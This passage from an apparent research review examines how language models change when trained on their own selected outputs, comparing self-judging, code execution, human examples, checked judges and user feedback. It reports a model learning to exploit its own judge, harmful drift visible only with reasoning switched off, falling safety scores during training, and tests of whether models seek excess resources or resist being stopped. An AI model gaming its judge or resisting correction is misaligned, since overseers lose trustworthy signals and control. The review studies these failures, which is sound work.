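Kaplan focuses on telling drift from noise. Kaplan first compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trains models on medical advice with increasing shares of subtly harmful answers to see how large a change must be for the test to detect it. The questions cover whether a model seeks more resources or access than it needs, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. The first two topics have 30 basic questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan treats each basic question as one unit in the statistics, because answers to different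 wordings of the same question are not independent.

The test could reliably detect changes of a few percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so adding questions improved precision more than using a better judge would. The drift was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

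Drift can stay hidden until a model's reasoning is switched off. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan asked the same questions with reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice increased, in line with measurements of its internal activity. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately with outside data, so the experiment does not show how often loops cause it. But developers who test each round of a reasoning model only with reasoning on could miss drift that appears when users turn reasoning off to save time or money.

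## Signals from outside the loop

When a model chooses which of its own outputs to learn from, it tends to make the same mistakes in judging them as it made in writing them. An outside signal, such as a program's output, a document or a user's reaction, can support improvement for longer even if it is just as inaccurate on average, because its errors need not match the model's.

### Why independent errors matter

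Suppose a model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, makes careless mistakes 35 per cent of the time and gives an answer based on a plausible misconception the remaining 5 per cent. When it judges answers, it passes 80 per cent of right ones, 20 per cent of careless mistakes and 95 per cent of those based on the misconception. An independent check also passes 80 per cent of right answers, but 30 per cent of wrong answers of either kind. At the start the two are about equally good judges, because the model passes 29 per cent of wrong answers overall.

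| Accuracy (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judge | 60.0 | 80.3 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 83.5 | 68.3 |
| Independent check | 60.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

These figures assume that the model imitates the selected answers perfectly and that each verdict is made afresh. Under the model's own judge, the ratio of misconception answers to right answers grows by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.19, every round. Accuracy still rises at first because careless mistakes are being removed, but it falls once few of them remain. The judge's pass rates stay the same throughout, so a loop's accuracy can rise and then fall even if the judging gets no worse.

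The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study by Tan and colleagues that found this kind of bias in practice. Rewards tied to confidence favoured the mistakes the model was most confident about. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, likewise warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

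### Running code and checking arithmetic

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes its own programming tasks, and a Python interpreter supplies the answers. For example, the model might write a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. In other tasks, the model has to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The model's reward for writing a task is 1 minus its success rate at solving that task, or zero if every attempt fails.

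Checking answers by executing code removes the wrong pseudo-labels that affect R-Zero, but it does not ensure that a task is worth solving. In the 15-round comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, Absolute Zero declined after round 9 even though it checks answers this way, and it lost more accuracy than R-Zero, which relies on votes.

He et al. report continued improvement without collapse on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. A solution takes some search to find but only one calculation to check. They trained the 1.7B and 4B base versions of Qwen3 on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000.

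They offer this as an example of an external reward, but during training the reward was the model's own verdict in response to a verification prompt. An exact scoring program was used to measure the results and to train a separate model for comparison. The experiment therefore shows how well a model's own judgement works when judging is easy, and provides little evidence about outside checks.

Both models did better with this reward than with one based on the average log-probability of their answers. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its judge, and the judge's verdicts matched the scoring program's less often. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the share of correct answers kept rising.

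The recovery in agreement is weak evidence that the judging improved. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the scoring program as often as the model was right, so agreement can rise only because the answers get better. The steady rise in correct answers is more convincing. Still, the same researchers' most stable voting run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, so recovery from a dip at step 200 does not rule out a later failure.

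The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from over 60 to over 80 per cent.

### Human examples and documents

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. The researchers used 1 or 5 per cent (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. The question writer receives up to five of these examples for each question it writes, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty.

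*SPICE* (2025) takes its questions from documents instead. The question writer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. If *v* is the variance of the solver's results, a valid question earns

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

When each result is either right or wrong, *v* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.28 when it succeeds nine times in ten and 0.04 when it always succeeds. A vague question can still earn a high reward, but the solver learns the document's answer rather than the most popular one. A large corpus also keeps supplying new subjects. However, the question writer can misread a passage, and the passage can be wrong.

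The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Average score (per cent) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 per cent of human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 per cent of human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
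| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5 per cent of the human data, R-Few beat R-Zero by 2.5 points at 4B and 3.0 at 8B. More than half of the 8B gain came from two small tests, AMC and GPQA-Diamond, so its exact size is uncertain. Yu and colleagues reran R-Zero but took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE report, which makes small differences between those methods hard to interpret.

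The ablations don't show how the human data helped. They separately remove the question writer's training, its warm-up and the selection by difficulty, but none tests a solver trained only on the 11,600 human questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary training on labelled data rather than from better self-written questions. The paper also describes a reward for questions that resemble the human ones, but the printed reward formula doesn't include it.

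The questions give better evidence that the examples steadied the loop. In R-Zero, the diversity of the questions, measured by how many distinct word pairs they contained, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs whatever their subject. In R-Few, both diversity and length stayed stable.

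R-Few trained the solver for 100 steps and the question writer for 50, in ten alternating rounds. It levelled off later than R-Zero, but ten rounds gives little time to see a decline, since R-Zero peaked only in round 9 of the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Final scores alone also cannot show whether SPICE would have declined with further training.

### Judges that are themselves checked

Most proofs in ordinary mathematical language cannot be checked mechanically, so a loop that trains on them needs a judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a judge model trained on proofs that human experts had scored. Such a judge can give a bad proof the right score but report faults that do not exist, so a second judge checks the reported faults. The model that writes the proofs receives one reward from the first judge and another for assessing its own proof accurately.

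As the proofs improved, people could no longer label them fast enough. The developers had the system examine each difficult proof many times and confirm any reported faults, then used the results as new labels for the judge. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The final model reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

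He and colleagues cite *DeepSeekMath-V2* in support of self-verification, but note that its implementation differs from theirs. The difference matters here because their Countdown judge relied only on a prompt, whereas DeepSeek's judge was first trained on human scores. Even so, repeated checks won't catch a fault that every copy of the judge misses.

To train Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters, Moonshot AI had one copy of the model answer open-ended requests and a critic compare the answers against written criteria. The developers kept updating the critic on tasks whose answers a program can verify. This stops the critic from drifting on those tasks, but it helps the critic judge essays only if better judgement of mathematics or code carries over to them.

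Both reports show that developers can use checked judges in very large models. However, they describe finished systems in which many parts changed together, so they do not show how many extra rounds of improvement came from the checking.

### Learning from users

The longest loop reported here ran for 365 rounds. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a small Qwen3 model that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most experiments used the 0.6B version in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The exam score was the average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 held-out shopping tasks.

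In a single run where attempts were judged by the true outcome, the score rose from 15 to 64 by day 14 and was still 61 after a year. In five runs where the model judged its own attempts after receiving the simulated user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and was 5 at the end of the year.

The comparison is imperfect because the self-judging models also retried failed tasks and trained on pairs of good and bad attempts. The skill was also simple, since the model mostly learned to buy something at all. It did so in 19 per cent of the exam tasks before training and in 99 per cent after two weeks with the true outcome, but the quality of its purchases hardly changed. The year-long run therefore shows that an accurate signal can preserve a skill, but it doesn't show that such a signal can keep producing new ones.

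Real users rarely report the true outcome, so Kongsilp trained a separate model with fixed weights to interpret their reactions. One version mistook polite thanks for approval. In one case, the shopping model had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Three of that version's five runs collapsed after the first night.

The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only 2 to 10 per cent of the accepted attempts over those 60 days were failures, so wrong lessons do not easily explain the fall.

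Repetition might explain why the two loops had different results. Each night's training reused the most recent 40 to 50 accepted attempts. When the true outcome determined acceptance, about 20 new attempts were added every day, so each was reused for only two or three days. When the cautious reader decided, only about two were added a day, so each stayed for roughly three weeks, and the model may have overfitted to them. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome loop to two accepted attempts a day.

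Users also cannot report what they do not know. In τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, customers could not see the database that determined whether their requests had succeeded. They often thanked the agent after a failure, and 80 per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the 1.7B model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent.

In that simulation, the 1.7B model's overall success rate fell from 23 to 13 per cent even though the signal was the true outcome and every lesson was correct. Nearly three-quarters of the lessons concerned airline bookings, where success rose from 28 to 35 per cent. In telecom support, which the model never practised, success fell from 32 to 10 per cent. The simulation had only three runs and the exams were small, but the telecom loss is too large to dismiss as noise.

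### Testing the ranking of signals

Chen and colleagues rank signals, with proof checkers at the top, and claim that self-improvement tends to be stronger with higher-ranked signals. Most strong checks exist in mathematics and programming, which model developers also emphasise in pretraining, so comparing results across papers can't separate the effect of the check from the effect of the subject.

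The runs above differ in length as much as in signal.

| Signal | Model | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution (Absolute Zero) | 4B | 15 rounds | Declined after round 9 |
| Own verdict on arithmetic (He and colleagues) | 1.7B and 4B | Beyond 200 steps | Temporary dip in judging, no reported collapse |
| Human examples and votes (R-Few) | 4B and 8B | 10 rounds | Later plateau than R-Zero |
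| True outcome, shopping (Kongsilp) | 0.6B | 365 rounds | Stable after the first weeks |
| True outcome, customer service (Kongsilp) | 1.7B | 30 rounds | Overall decline |
| Cautious reading of users, shopping (Kongsilp) | 0.6B | 60 rounds | Declined after two weeks |

Comparisons within one task mostly support the ranking. In WebShop, improvement lasted longer with the true outcome than with self-judgement. In the Knights and Knaves experiments of Qi and colleagues, the answer key gave better results than the model's own verdicts.

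Ranking signals by strength often fails to predict results across different tasks. Absolute Zero has a stronger check than R-Zero but scored lower on the nine benchmarks, perhaps because its programming tasks are less relevant to what they test. Its performance also declined despite correct feedback, as performance did in the customer service case. Signal strength affects how many mistakes enter training, but the choice and variety of tasks and the amount of repetition can still end the improvement.

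How much outside information a loop needs is unknown. Chen and colleagues describe *Mirror Loop*, a study in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without training. The change per round fell by 55 per cent, and a single outside check in the third round restored it. This suggests that a little outside information can have a large effect, although new wording does not necessarily make an answer better. R-Few's results also suggest that a small amount helps disproportionately, since the first 1 per cent of human data produced more of the gain over R-Zero at 4B than the next 4 per cent did.

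### Where outside checks fall short

He et al. argue that a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. This is true of the compiler, but incomplete tests can become less useful. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's programs are right, 35 per cent have bugs that the tests catch and 5 per cent have bugs that they miss. At first, one in eight wrong programs passes the tests. If a round of training eliminates every program that fails, about 92 per cent of the remaining programs are right, and all the wrong ones pass.

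Accuracy then stops rising at 92 per cent. It falls only if something else favours the faulty programs, such as being shorter or easier to learn. New tests would help if they cover the missing case. Tests that the model writes itself may not help, because they can share the errors of the code written alongside them, as Chen and colleagues note.

Many useful tasks have no test. The same survey describes *SoundnessBench*, in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already scored for soundness. The models were consistently too optimistic. A loop that trained a model to propose research would therefore need a better judge than any of them, or have to wait for the results of the proposed experiments.

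Values are even harder to check, because people disagree about the right answer and no program can settle the disagreement. Mechanically checking one skill does not also protect values. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe during Absolute Zero training, even though code execution verified their programming answers. User approval is an unreliable substitute, since customers in τ²-bench thanked the agent even when it had failed in ways they could not see. Developers can test refusals or particular opinions after each round, but people still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

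### From small models to large ones

If a judge scores a certain mistake above the right answer, the mistake will spread in a model of any size that trains on the judge's choices. Size does affect how often the model makes such mistakes and how well it detects them, so the round in which a 4B model peaks is a poor guide to when a much larger model will peak.

A larger judge can still misread user reactions. Kongsilp trained the model that interprets these reactions on labels from Qwen3-32B, which is more than 50 times the size of the 0.6B model. Qwen3-32B labelled as approval about half of the reactions that it had itself written to be sarcastic or politely unhappy.

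The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, that self-improvement is real but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He is writing about AI systems that help develop their successors, which is a broader process than training a model on its own selected answers. His reasons include that agents can automatically optimise only narrow goals, that there is competition for computing resources, and that running many similar agents at once brings diminishing returns.

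To illustrate the last point, he uses Amdahl's law. If *n* agents can share a fraction *s* of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/n}.$$

By Amdahl's law, when agents can share 90 per cent of the work, ten of them speed it up by a factor of 5.3 and a hundred by 9.2, and no number of agents can speed it up by more than a factor of 10. Similar agents tend to propose similar solutions, much as repeated samples from one model do. The essay contains no measurements, and Amdahl's law limits only speed, so we cannot use either to predict whether a large model in a training loop will get worse. Better agents could increase the share of work that needs no human attention.

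Published evidence from the largest models is scarce and selective. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have reported loops that worked, and laboratories have little reason to publish ones that failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own survey. They also cite Anthropic's statement that its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, but that figure measures how much the models contribute to development, not whether training on their own outputs keeps improving them. To find out whether large models follow the same rise and fall, researchers would need scores from every round, including those after the best one, on a fixed set of held-out tasks.
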